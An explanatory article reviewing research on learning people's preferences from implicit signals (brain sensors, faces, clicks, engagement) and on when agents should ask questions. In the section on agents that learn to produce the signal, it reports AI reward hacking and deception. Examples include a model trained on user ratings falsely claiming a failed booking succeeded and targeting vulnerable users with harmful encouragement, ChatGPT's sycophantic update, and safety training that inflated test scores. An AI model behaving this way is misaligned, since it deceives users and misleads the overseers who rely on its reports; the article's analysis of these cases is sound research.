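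People also filled in a standard workload questionnaire about mental demand, effort, frustration and similar burdens, and rated the active tasks as more demanding in nearly every respect. Everyone did the passive tasks first, so tiredness may explain part of the difference. Participants described passively watching the two games as "boring", and Santaniello and colleagues suspect that the boredom weakened the brain signals.

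The study compares watching a spacecraft with flying one. Flying is much more work than pressing a thumbs-up or answering an occasional question, so the study doesn't show that watching is easier than ordinary explicit feedback. Watching a robot so that it can read brain signals also takes extra time, unless the person would have been watching anyway.

In a follow-up, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) used recordings from 21 people to train a simulated arm. They compared it with an arm trained on the same recorded movements without the brain signals. The signals clearly sped up learning when the software used them to adjust its estimates of how good each action was in the long run. They helped a little when it used them to decide which past movements to train on more often, and hardly at all when it added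 them to the reward.

The last result contrasts with the EEG experiment by Kim and colleagues, who did add the signal to the reward. At their best setting, the signal sped up learning with recordings from nearly all 12 people, including some whose signals the software decoded only moderately well. The two teams used different sensors and training methods, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

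Recordings from passive tasks also led to faster learning than recordings from active ones. The passive recordings gave the arm better examples, since about half of the movements people watched were good, whereas beginners steering the arm often failed. The faster learning therefore doesn't mean that people teach better by watching.

The brain signals helped only early in training, until the arm could do the task about a fifth of the time. Santaniello and colleagues also note that their decoder learned to recognise actions that differed from those of well-trained programs, which may not be the actions the viewer disliked. The signals might therefore reduce the teaching needed for basic skills, but the experiment offers little evidence that they could spare a cook from explaining how they like their pizza made.

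### Calibration and sensors

Implicit feedback also creates work. Before the main session, each of the 21 cooks made a practice pizza with a simple preference that the researchers already knew. The software used it to estimate β for that person's actions and button presses. Each cook therefore made one calibration pizza for every three learning pizzas, although a robot that stayed in someone's kitchen could use the same calibration for many more.

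One pizza also provides little data for estimating β. Suppose the cook makes five choices, each between two options that differ in value by one unit. The best-fitting β is about 1.4 if the cook picks the worse option once, but infinite if the cook never does, and no real person has an infinite β. One lucky choice can therefore make someone look perfectly reliable, and overestimating β was the more harmful mistake in the simulation. More practice would improve the estimate but take more of the cook's time.

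Brain decoders also need labelled data from each new person, and people have to wear the equipment. In the sessions described in *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), people rested for 20 seconds before each task so that the researchers could calibrate the headband. They completed three or four tasks of two to five minutes each in a session of up to an hour, so an hour could yield between six and twenty minutes of recordings. Much of the remaining time went on consent forms, instructions and questionnaires that a product wouldn't need, but the sensor would still need to be fitted and calibrated.

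Cameras are less trouble because people don't have to wear them. Stiber and colleagues still needed two, placed so that the person's face was always in view.

### Exploration

An agent that learns only by observing can't learn whether people would prefer options they never encounter. If the pizza robot always brings the sauce first, the cook may use it, and the robot won't discover that the cook would rather have started with the cheese. To learn more, the robot sometimes has to try something it isn't sure about. Machine-learning researchers call this exploration, and the cook has to put up with the tries that turn out badly.

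Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn* describes an experiment on how much of this people will tolerate. Over 600 people looked for a film to watch on an invented streaming service. They could shortlist promising films, and a panel showed five recommendations based on their shortlist. The researchers replaced between zero and all five of these with randomly chosen films.

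With one or two random films, people didn't rate the recommendations as significantly less relevant, helpful or transparent, and they interacted with them about as much as before. With many random films, the ratings fell significantly and people interacted with the recommendations far less. Too much exploration therefore partly defeats its purpose, because the system gets fewer clicks to learn from. *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage* (Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues, 2018), the research paper on the experiment, describes this response as non-linear, because a little exploration does almost no harm but the harm then rises steeply.

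The researchers chose films at random to test the worst case for exploration, so people might tolerate more experiments from a system that picked them more carefully. But each person chose only one film, and two random suggestions out of five might become irritating if they appeared every evening.

The result also depends on viewers being able to ignore the random films and choose from the rest. A robot that hands over one ingredient at a time can't offer four safer choices alongside an experimental one. When it explores, the cook gets the wrong jar and has to wait for the right one, which may well be more annoying than a quick question about the cheese.

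## How can implicit signals mislead or intrude?

An agent can record every frown and click accurately and still be wrong about what a person wants. A reaction can have several causes, and people often do things they wouldn't choose on reflection. An agent that earns reward from good reactions may also learn to produce those reactions without doing what the person wants. Passive sensing also collects information that people may not have chosen to share.

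### Frowns and silence

A cook who frowns when a robot hands over a jar may dislike the robot's choice or be worrying about the dough. Suppose the cook frowns 40% of the time when the robot brings the wrong jar and 10% of the time when it brings the right one. If the robot starts with even odds, a frown raises its estimate that the jar was wrong to 80%. Now suppose the cook is also chopping onions, which cause a frown in 30% of handovers whatever the robot does. The correct estimate is then only 61%.

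Checking the timing, as the robot in Stiber and colleagues' experiment did, helps only a little, because the arm may move while the cook is chopping. Asking a follow-up question, as that robot also did, would still work.

The same reaction can also mean different things from different people. Lindner and El-Assady point out that a doctor might judge an AI system's output more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. They expect learning to be harder with models that account for such differences. Learning more about each person also takes more data from that person.

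Feedback can change even when the preference stays the same. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes policy shaping, in which a trainer praises a mediocre action because it improves on the agent's earlier behaviour, then criticises it once the agent can do better. An agent that treats each piece of feedback as a fixed score would infer that the trainer's preference had changed.

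Silence is even harder to interpret. Cui and colleagues note that some researchers use "implicit feedback" to mean whatever a person implies by not responding. The review *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes some trainers who reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, others who mostly punish mistakes, and others who hardly respond at all.

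Suppose a trainer praises 80% of correct actions and never comments on mistakes. If an action had a 50% chance of being correct, silence lowers that chance to 17%. If the trainer instead criticises 80% of mistakes and never praises anything, silence raises it to 83%. An agent that considers both habits equally likely should keep its estimate at 50%.

The agent can try to learn the trainer's habit along with the preference. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* introduces two algorithms that account for the trainer's strategy, and reports that interpreting a lack of feedback accurately can significantly speed up learning. Designers can also tell trainers in advance how the agent will interpret their silence. Cederborg and colleagues did this in an experiment mentioned in the 2021 review, and the agent then had to interpret silence that way to perform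 well.

Neither remedy helps if the person has stopped paying attention. According to Poole and Lee, systems that use error signals from the brain have mostly treated the absence of a signal as approval. These systems still learned, but a daydreaming viewer also produces no error signals, and the agent would treat that inattention as approval.

### When people do more than they want to

A guest at a party eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves them and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will take it away. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to introduce a mathematical model of what goes wrong when online platforms infer preferences from engagement, such as time spent or items viewed.

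In the model, each user has an impulsive side, which reacts only to the latest item, and a reflective side, which thinks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues call these system 1 and system 2, and treat the reflective side's wishes as what the person really wants. A visit to the platform has two phases:

1. At first the user wants to be there. After each item there is a probability q that they still want more, so they want 1/(1 − q) items on average. Each one is worth v to them and costs W, the value of whatever else they could be doing.
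2. Once the user has had enough, impulse may keep them scrolling. Each item has a probability p of triggering the urge to see one more, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness". The extra items number p/(1 − p) on average. They are worth nothing to the user but still cost W each.

This gives two formulas:

average items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

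If the benefit would be negative, the user stays away. The table shows an example with v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, so the user wants ten items per visit.

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 (the user has quit) |

A platform that measured only the length of visits would seem to be improving as moreishness rose, until the user suddenly left at a moreishness of about 0.83. Better content could lengthen visits in the same way. If nothing were moreish and the user simply wanted 14 items instead of ten, visits would also last 14 items, but the benefit would be 7, compared with 1 in the moreish case. The platform couldn't use visit length alone to tell the two cases apart.

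Moreish content may also be more enjoyable, so it isn't always bad. Suppose v rises by 0.04 for every 0.1 increase in p. The user would then benefit most at p = 0.5, viewing 11 items per visit for a benefit of 6. The platform would get its longest visits at about p = 0.9, where the user views nearly 19 items and gains nothing.

The platform in this model tries to make people happy but fails because it assumes that longer visits mean happier users. The model doesn't show how common this problem is on real platforms. Its assumption that the reflective side is the real person is also disputable, since someone who says they would rather watch documentaries may be describing the person they would like to be.

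Some evidence suggests that the length of a visit is a poor guide to how people feel about it, and that what they do in the app is more informative. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) summarises research by Lukoff and colleagues on 86,402 sessions of app use. Whether people had opened the app for a purpose or out of habit predicted how meaningful or problematic a session felt, but the session's length didn't. Cho and colleagues found that people rarely regretted messaging or posting but often regretted scrolling through feeds. Most of the sessions they regretted had begun with a meaningful purpose and drifted into mindless use.

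Kleinberg and colleagues suggest ways for a platform to tell whether its content is more like potato chips or salad. It could survey a few people after their visits and check whether longer visits get better or worse ratings. It could also ask people how much time they want to spend and compare their answers with how much they do spend. Without asking anyone, it could count how many people still visit, since rising engagement among those who stay may hide the fact that others have left. Or it could insert a break and see how many people leave. Zero regret would be a bad target, though, because people who never open the app don't regret using it either.

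### Feeds that people use and feeds that they say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) compared engagement with preference among 806 Twitter users recruited in February 2023. Twitter had one feed that ranked tweets by how likely people were to reply, retweet, linger and so on, and another that showed the latest tweets from accounts they followed. The researchers collected the first ten tweets each person would have seen in each feed, mixed them together and asked about every one, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

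The table shows how tweets in the engagement feed differed from those in the chronological feed. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers varied within the chronological feed. All the differences listed were statistically significant.

| Rating by the reader | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
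| Wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Author sounds angry, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author sounds angry, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Political tweet is hostile to the reader's opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Feels better about political opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Feels happy after reading, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Feels angry after reading, all tweets | +0.27 |

Overall, people liked the engagement feed very slightly more, so engagement carried some information about what they wanted. But they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's experiments had found that the engagement feed made people spend more time on the platform, so a company that looked only at usage would have counted it as a clear success.

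Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from each person's answers, using the ten tweets they most wanted to see out of about twenty. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Asking people what they want can therefore produce a feed that confirms their views. When the researchers broke ties by choosing tweets without such hostility, the feed became much less hostile and no longer showed people more of their own side.

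The third feed was drawn from only twenty tweets, half of them picked for engagement, so a real platform might do better. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. Milli and colleagues also can't rule out that rating so many tweets tired the participants.

A platform may be able to avoid some of the harm without surveying everyone. In a two-month field experiment, researchers at Northwestern University (2026) tested a feed that gave less prominence to extremely active posters and to posts likely to be toxic, comparing it with an engagement feed and a chronological feed. The new feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content, and they enjoyed the platform as much as before.

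Surveys reflect people's preferences more accurately than behaviour does, but few people answer them. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) cites several studies in which questionnaires matched people's preferences better than their behaviour did, but describes the answers as sparse. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports that the team behind POPROX, a news recommender, kept its weekly surveys as short as it could and still got very low engagement.

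*Compass* (2026) describes a system that has people reflect on their preferences inside the feed instead of on a separate settings page. Its feeds matched people's preferences well from the start. The comparison feeds improved faster but were still a worse match at the end. One person who had the separate controls forgot they existed. People with Compass refined their preferences and pressed "like" or "dislike" significantly more often, so the better-matched feeds came with more explicit feedback. They rated their scrolling as more purposeful, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

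### Agents that learn to produce the signal

If a robot loses reward whenever its camera detects a frown, it can avoid the penalty by bringing the cook the right jar or by handing over jars when the cook's face is turned away. Reinforcement learning favours whatever earns more reward, and keeping frowns off camera may be easier than learning what the cook wants. The programming model Composer found a loophole of this kind when it put off risky edits by asking questions.

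Nagarajan (2026) argues in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* that devices controlled by brain signals carry a similar risk. Someone who can't speak might use such a device to write messages, with a language model turning a few uncertain words into a fluent sentence. If correcting the sentence is exhausting, the user may accept one that is only roughly what they meant. A system that learns from how quickly people accept its sentences would then fill in more of them by guessing, and the messages would sound less and less like the user.

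Nagarajan uses the term "neuroadaptive overfitting" for when a system adapts its help to a person's signals in ways that improve a short-term measure, such as speed or effort, but harm something the person or their doctor cares about more. For example, a rehabilitation robot that adapts by making every movement easy could leave a patient with too little practice to recover. Unlike ordinary overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely, this kind develops while someone is using the device. The term doesn't cover a device that always helps too much without adapting.

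The proposed remedy is to match the help to the risk:

- When the signals are clear and little is at stake, the device acts at once.
- When it is less certain, it offers alternatives or asks for a quick confirmation.
- When it is very uncertain or a mistake could be serious, it asks explicitly, declines to act or hands control back.

Nagarajan presents this as an argument with predictions and reports no experiment. Researchers could test the predictions by giving two systems the same decoded brain signals, varying only the help the systems provide, and asking users whether the finished sentences were really theirs. The best objection to the argument is that people who tire quickly may need fast help more than perfect control, and Nagarajan accepts this point. Frequent confirmations would also bring back the burden that implicit signals were meant to remove, and Nagarajan lists "confirmation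 burden" among the things to measure.

Explicit feedback can fail in the same way. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made ChatGPT flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. Among other changes, the company had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional source of reward. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that ratings can favour agreeable answers. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

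Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but the company's standard tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. The trial measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was poorly suited to revealing that the model had learned to please people who give ratings. OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The company has since committed to blocking releases over concerns about behaviour even when the numbers look good. Its explanation is an early assessment, and the update combined several changes, so the incident doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

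In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Llama on ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

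In another task, simulated users asked for support with problems such as drug use. Even when only 2% of them rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, it learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. But the researchers made those users easier to recognise than they would normally be, by having another model write descriptions that implied they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot.

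Two attempted fixes had mixed results. Adding safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using other models to filter out bad conversations worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The users were all simulated, so the experiment shows what training on ratings can produce but doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

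Any signal, including an explicit rating, can become a poor guide once a system is rewarded for producing it. These cases therefore don't show that implicit feedback is safer or more dangerous than ratings, and a designer using either needs another way to check whether people are getting what they want.

### People who know what the system is tracking

People can also shape the signal deliberately. Someone who enjoys a song may skip it because they don't want many more like it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people do this. They had 750 people use a music player they had built. The software was the same for everyone, but after a warm-up they told some participants that it learned mainly from likes and dislikes, told others that it learned mainly from listening time, and gave the rest no such information.

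People who thought a music service learned from likes and dislikes used those buttons an average of 11.7 times in a five-minute session, compared with 6.4 times for people who thought it learned from listening time. People who weren't told what it learned from fell in between. Cen and colleagues take this to mean that people already assume music services learn from likes, and act accordingly.

Half of the participants also expected personal recommendations at the end, while the others believed the software was learning about people's musical tastes in general. Those who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, and skipped three more songs within five seconds. They seem to have hurried through the songs to teach the software more. A quick skip, which normally looks like dislike, may therefore have meant only that the person had heard enough to judge the song.

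Some participants may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. What they heard about likes or listening time affected them about equally whether or not they expected recommendations, which is odd if they were trying to get better ones. The effect of expecting recommendations is better evidence that they were trying to influence them, because it also appeared in behaviour the instructions never mentioned, such as other clicks on the player. In a later survey, nearly half of the participants said they definitely tried to do this on real platforms. Some used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods.

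Strategic behaviour doesn't always mislead a system. When someone skips a song they enjoy because they don't want more like it, they are giving the system accurate information. They are teaching it, so their skip is closer to explicit feedback, although it looks the same as an ordinary one. Problems arise when the company changes its algorithm and reuses the old data, because people had adapted their behaviour to how they thought the old algorithm worked.

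Steering a system this way can take a lot of work. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models someone who wants calm music while working but gets drawn in by a favourite singer. The platform in this model optimizes only for engagement, unlike the one in the chips example. Suppose the singer's songs keep the person listening three times as long as calm music does. If the person always accepts calm music, they would have to turn down the singer more than two-thirds of the time before the platform would do better by recommending calm music.

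Each refusal also means missing a song the person would have enjoyed, so refusing is worthwhile only for someone who plans far enough ahead. Shirali measures the burden on people by how far ahead they must plan. Those who don't plan that far ahead end up with what suits the platform. In the model, an extra button for signalling strong disinterest greatly shortens the necessary planning horizon, even though pressing it is a slight nuisance. This suggests that a little explicit feedback can save people from managing their implicit feedback, but nobody has yet tested the prediction in this form on real users.

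People may click on something to influence what others see, so a click may not reflect their own tastes. In a survey reported in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026), 32 of 100 people had interacted with something, or avoided doing so, for this reason. On TikTok, for example, readers have organised to promote books by authors they believe the algorithm neglects. When Fedorova and colleagues simulated such a campaign with data from the book site Goodreads, recommendations improved for readers with unusual tastes and overall accuracy hardly fell, although the campaign's clicks misrepresented the participants' own tastes.

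### Consent and privacy

People can decide what to reveal before they press a button, but a camera or brain sensor records their reactions without giving them that chance. For example, someone can hide their taste for a song by skipping it, but they can't easily hide an error-related potential, a brain response to a perceived mistake.

The people who watched the simulated taxi, and those whose brain signals steered the cursor, didn't know that software was learning from their reactions. If a product did this, people would be training a system without having agreed to.

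Zhao and Xu (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards*, recommend that designers tell people how a system collects and processes their data. The music experiment suggests that people who know what a system tracks may change what they do, which makes the signal partly explicit. Disclosure is still worthwhile, because people can't consent to tracking they don't know about.

Laboratory ratings are weak evidence that people would accept passive sensing in daily life. The people who liked being watched by Stiber's robot had volunteered and could leave the cameras behind afterwards. An employee who needs the job, or a guest in a kitchen with a camera, has less choice about being watched.

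Since February 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A school therefore can't use software that judges from pupils' faces whether they are enjoying a lesson. The Act's preamble counts satisfaction and amusement as emotions but not physical states such as pain or fatigue, so the ban doesn't cover detecting that a driver is falling asleep.

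The ban leaves out much of this kind of learning. It doesn't cover a robot in a home kitchen. The European Commission's guidelines also limit it to inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so a chatbot at work may still infer frustration from what an employee types. It is less clear how the ban would apply to a warehouse robot that watches workers' faces. Its software might look only for signs that the robot had made a mistake, but a regulator could argue that this requires inferring displeasure.

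In 2024, Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information covered by their privacy laws. Colorado requires companies to get consent before they process sensitive data, but its definition includes neural data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone. A headset that decoded whether its wearer liked a picture might fall outside that definition. California gives people a right to limit how companies use their sensitive information. Its definition of neural data has no such condition, but it excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, so a preference decoded from EEG could count as neural data while the same preference inferred from a camera image would not.

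## When is it worth asking, and how should an agent ask?

An agent should ask a question when it expects the improvement in its decision to outweigh the burden on the person. Decision theorists call this expected improvement the value of information, and they worked out its mathematics in the 1960s. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this kind of reasoning to office software. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the software can take the next step.

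### Ask, act or do nothing

Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings. It read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to make an appointment. It could then do nothing, ask whether the user wanted help, or open the calendar and fill in the details.

The best option depends on how well each one turns out when the user wants an appointment and when they don't. The values here are invented, on a scale where 1 is best:

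| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the calendar | 1 | 0.4 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

Asking is a little worse than giving wanted help straight away, but better than giving unwanted help. If LookOut weights these values by its estimated probability that the user wants help, it should do nothing below 33%, ask between 33% and 60%, and fill in the calendar above 60%.

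The thresholds depend on the situation. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted calendar might be worth 0 instead of 0.4, and LookOut should then be 78% sure before acting without asking. Users could set the values or the thresholds themselves. LookOut also delayed its offers of help, and waited longer after long messages, because people wanted to finish reading first.

### A worked example

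Suppose an agent is 70% sure that the user prefers option A to option B. A right choice scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1. If the agent chooses A without asking, its expected score is 0.70. If it asks, and the user always answers correctly, it scores 1 minus 0.1, or 0.9, so it should ask.

Now suppose the agent first notices an implicit signal, such as the user lingering over A. Users do this 80% of the time if they prefer A and 30% of the time if they don't. By Bayes' rule, the agent's belief rises to:

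(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.86

The gain from asking falls to 0.14, which still justifies the question. A second, independent signal of the same strength makes it unnecessary to ask.

| What the agent has seen | Belief that the user prefers A | Gain from asking | Worth a cost of 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.30 | Yes |
| One signal | 0.86 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Two independent signals | 0.94 | 0.06 | No |

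An agent that watches for both signals will see both about 48% of the time, and should ask in all other cases. After subtracting the penalty for its questions, it will average 0.92, compared with 0.90 if it always asked, 0.82 if it relied on the signals and never asked, and 0.70 if it ignored the signals and never asked. In this example, watching for signals is hardly better overall than always asking, but it spares the user about half of the questions.

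The calculation changes if users sometimes answer wrongly. If one answer in ten is wrong, asking gains 0.20 when the agent has seen no signals and only 0.04 after one. After two signals, asking gains nothing, because even an answer of "B" would only lower the agent's confidence in A to 65%, and it would still choose A.

### Rising costs and overlapping signals

A question may burden users more if they have just answered several others. Suppose each question in the past hour adds 0.05 to the burden of the next. After one recent question, the burden is 0.15, so asking isn't worthwhile if the agent has seen even a single signal. After four, the burden is 0.30, which cancels the gain from asking even if the agent has seen no signals.

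The agent should also consider the questions it will need to ask later. After one signal, asking has a net benefit of 0.04. But if the agent will have to ask about something else within the hour, asking now reduces the net benefit of that later question by 0.05, so it would do better not to ask now.

The figure of 0.05 is invented, and a real agent would have to estimate its own. *BusyBody*, by Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, describes a system that learns to use a person's computer activity and other context to predict how disruptive an interruption would be. During a training phase, it occasionally asks people how interruptible they feel, and these questions are themselves interruptions. *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models* (2008) reports a field study of this problem, comparing random questioning with methods that weigh each question's disruption against its long-term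 benefit to the system's predictions.

The other doubtful assumption is that the two signals are independent. A user may linger over A and return to it only because its picture is bigger. If the second signal just repeats the first, the agent should keep its belief at 0.86 and ask. If the second signal copies the first signal half the time and is otherwise independent, the agent should raise its belief to 0.90, and asking is still barely worthwhile. An agent that assumes full independence will raise its belief to 0.94 in both cases and skip the question.

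The loss from that mistake is at most 0.04 here, but it grows as the agent receives more signals. Ten repetitions of the first signal would make the agent more than 99.99% sure of A, even though it learned nothing after the first. This error is easy to make with passive sensing because a camera can record the same frown many times a second.

### Asking less often

Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019), in *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping*, tested a simpler rule on people who were busy with something else. Twelve people taught a robot to sort four cups by colour, pressing "Good" or "Bad" after the actions they watched. Between times, they copied lists of words by hand at another table. Everyone worked under three arrangements:

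- **AMPS.** People decided for themselves when to watch the robot and when to copy words.
- **AMPS Interval.** The robot asked for feedback at regular intervals.
- **Active AMPS.** The robot asked only if it knew of no approved action for its current situation, and only if it had taken a minimum number of actions since its last request.

| Average over 12 robot actions | AMPS | AMPS Interval | Active AMPS |
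|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that received feedback | 5.83 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Words copied | 76.75 | 120.17 | 136.25 |
| Annoyance (1 = low, 4 = high) | 1.83 | 1.50 | 1.33 |

People copied 77.5% more words with Active AMPS than with AMPS, while the robot received 48.5% less feedback. Regular requests alone accounted for about three-quarters of the extra words, so much of the benefit came from the robot telling people when to come and when to leave. When the robot chose more carefully when to ask, people copied 13% more words than they did with regular requests. Simon's teachers had mostly preferred to decide when it could ask, but in this study the people who managed their own time got much less of their other work done.

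The differences in annoyance weren't statistically significant, and all the scores were low. The robot learned about equally well under all three arrangements, though a difference was unlikely to show with only twelve actions. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues had also trained the robot beforehand, until Active AMPS was starting to ask less often than AMPS Interval. Early in training, the two would have asked about equally often.

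Over a longer simulation, Active AMPS needed feedback on about 19 actions, compared with 185 for AMPS Interval, and it learned faster. But the simulated teacher never made a mistake. The robot stops asking about a situation once any action there has more approval than disapproval, so a single mistaken "Good" from a real teacher could make it stop asking too soon.

### Asking easier questions

An agent can also make each question easier. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that has to learn how fast to move. It treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely to be the right one. It asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, because a reliable answer would rule out half the possibilities, but people can't tell the two speeds apart.

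The robot's mistake is to consider only how much an answer could rule out. Bıyık and colleagues prove that under one popular method of this kind, a question with two identical options gets the highest possible score. They recommend maximising the expected information instead, which they write as a difference:

information = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's uncertainty about the answer

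If the robot asks about speeds of 4.9 and 5.1, it can't predict the answer, so it has one bit of uncertainty. But the person is choosing almost at random, which is also about one bit, so the question yields almost no information. Suppose the robot instead asks about 2 and 8, and the person would pick the speed they prefer 95% of the time. The robot is just as uncertain as before, but the person's uncertainty is only 0.29 bits, so the question yields 0.71 bits. The formula therefore favours easy questions without a separate measure of difficulty.

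In a study with a real robot, people found the questions chosen this way easier, and in simulations the robot learned faster. Bıyık and colleagues also add a stopping rule. They subtract a penalty from each question's information, and the robot stops asking when the result is negative for every question. The penalty can depend on how long the question takes to answer or how many similar questions the person has already seen. A designer still has to decide how many bits of information a minute of someone's time is worth, and, as in the worked example, some bits make no difference to what the robot does.

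In *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization*, Oh, Lee and Ok (2024) try to reduce the number of comparisons a chatbot needs to learn someone's priorities, such as how much they value humour relative to helpfulness. Their method picks two answers that the user seems equally likely to prefer, so each choice makes about half of the possible priorities less likely. It allows for mistaken choices but doesn't avoid pairs that are hard to tell apart, which was the problem with the robot's question about speed. They tested it on simulated users.

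*Preference is More than Comparisons*, by Wang, Sun and Li, reduces the number of questions by applying the result of one comparison to similar options. Someone who prefers a thriller to a comedy then doesn't have to compare every thriller with every comedy. How well this works depends on whether the options are alike in the ways that matter to that person.

### Richer questions for the same effort

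Giving more information doesn't always feel like more work. In *Who doesn’t like dinosaurs?*, Schnabel, Ramos and Amershi (2020) watched 23 people choose their favourite articles and pictures and explain why. They used the explanations to design TellY, a questionnaire with four questions about qualities people like, activities they enjoy, things that inspire them, and their current goals. People answer by ticking boxes such as "rustic", "cooking" or "learn a language".

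They then recruited 518 people online and gave each of them one of four questionnaires. Afterwards, everyone bookmarked at least three of 12 articles and three of 12 pictures, and the researchers tested how well software could predict the bookmarks from the answers.

| Questionnaire | Effort (1 to 7) | Median seconds | Prediction (F1 score, 1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick topics of interest | 2.27 | 16 | 0.30 |
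| Rate 12 example items | 2.53 | 55 | 0.30 |
| Personality quiz | 2.30 | 29 | 0.26 |
| TellY | 2.26 | 38 | 0.34 |

TellY gave the best predictions. It took more than twice as long as picking topics, but its effort rating didn't differ significantly from the others, so here too time was a poor guide to how hard the questions felt.

People were also poor judges of which questionnaire was most useful. Those who picked topics rated their answers as more informative than TellY users rated theirs, but the topics predicted bookmarks less well than the TellY answers did. An agent can't rely on people to recognise a useful question, which makes it harder to motivate them by explaining the question's purpose.

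Schnabel and colleagues took TellY's tick-box options from what people had said about the same articles and a similar set of pictures. This gave TellY an advantage, so its lead might shrink with new material. People also filled it in once, before they started the task, so it couldn't interrupt them.

### Clarifying questions from language models

A language-model agent faces the same choice when a request is unclear. If someone asks for a flight to London without mentioning a budget, the agent can guess or ask. Several studies from 2026 tested ways to make agents ask only when it helps, but most used simulated users.

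M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, did test their agent with people. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to ask better questions before writing a description for an image generator:

1. They took a detailed description of a photograph, removed some of the details, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request.
2. The model questioned a simulated user that had the full description but revealed only what the model asked about.
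3. The model wrote its own description and earned reward for each missing detail it had recovered.

When the model could ask one question per missing detail and the simulated user answered them all, training raised the share of missing details it recovered from 28% to 78%. When it couldn't ask anything, it recovered about 14% with or without training, so the improvement came from asking better questions.

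The researchers then had 76 people try to recreate photographs with the model's help. People wrote their own requests and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. The last row of the table shows the gain in similarity to the reference description from the person's first request to the final description, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

| Average per photograph | Before training | After training |
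|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Seconds | 533.7 | 439.9 |
| Improvement in similarity | 0.018 | 0.035 |

People answered 43% fewer questions, finished 18% sooner and got better results, but each question was about 21 words longer and each answer about 17 words longer. M R and colleagues point out that these measures don't show that mental load was lower. People may have stopped sooner because they had already said what mattered, or because the long questions put them off. The better results fit the first explanation, but people didn't report their reasons for stopping.

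The model in this experiment asked a question every turn until the person had had enough, so the experiment tested which questions it asked but not how well it could decide when to stop. In simulations where the trained models could choose when to stop asking, they stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the missing details. The people in the study also had a photograph to copy, so they could look up every answer, whereas someone who wants a picture for their living room may not know what they prefer until they see it.

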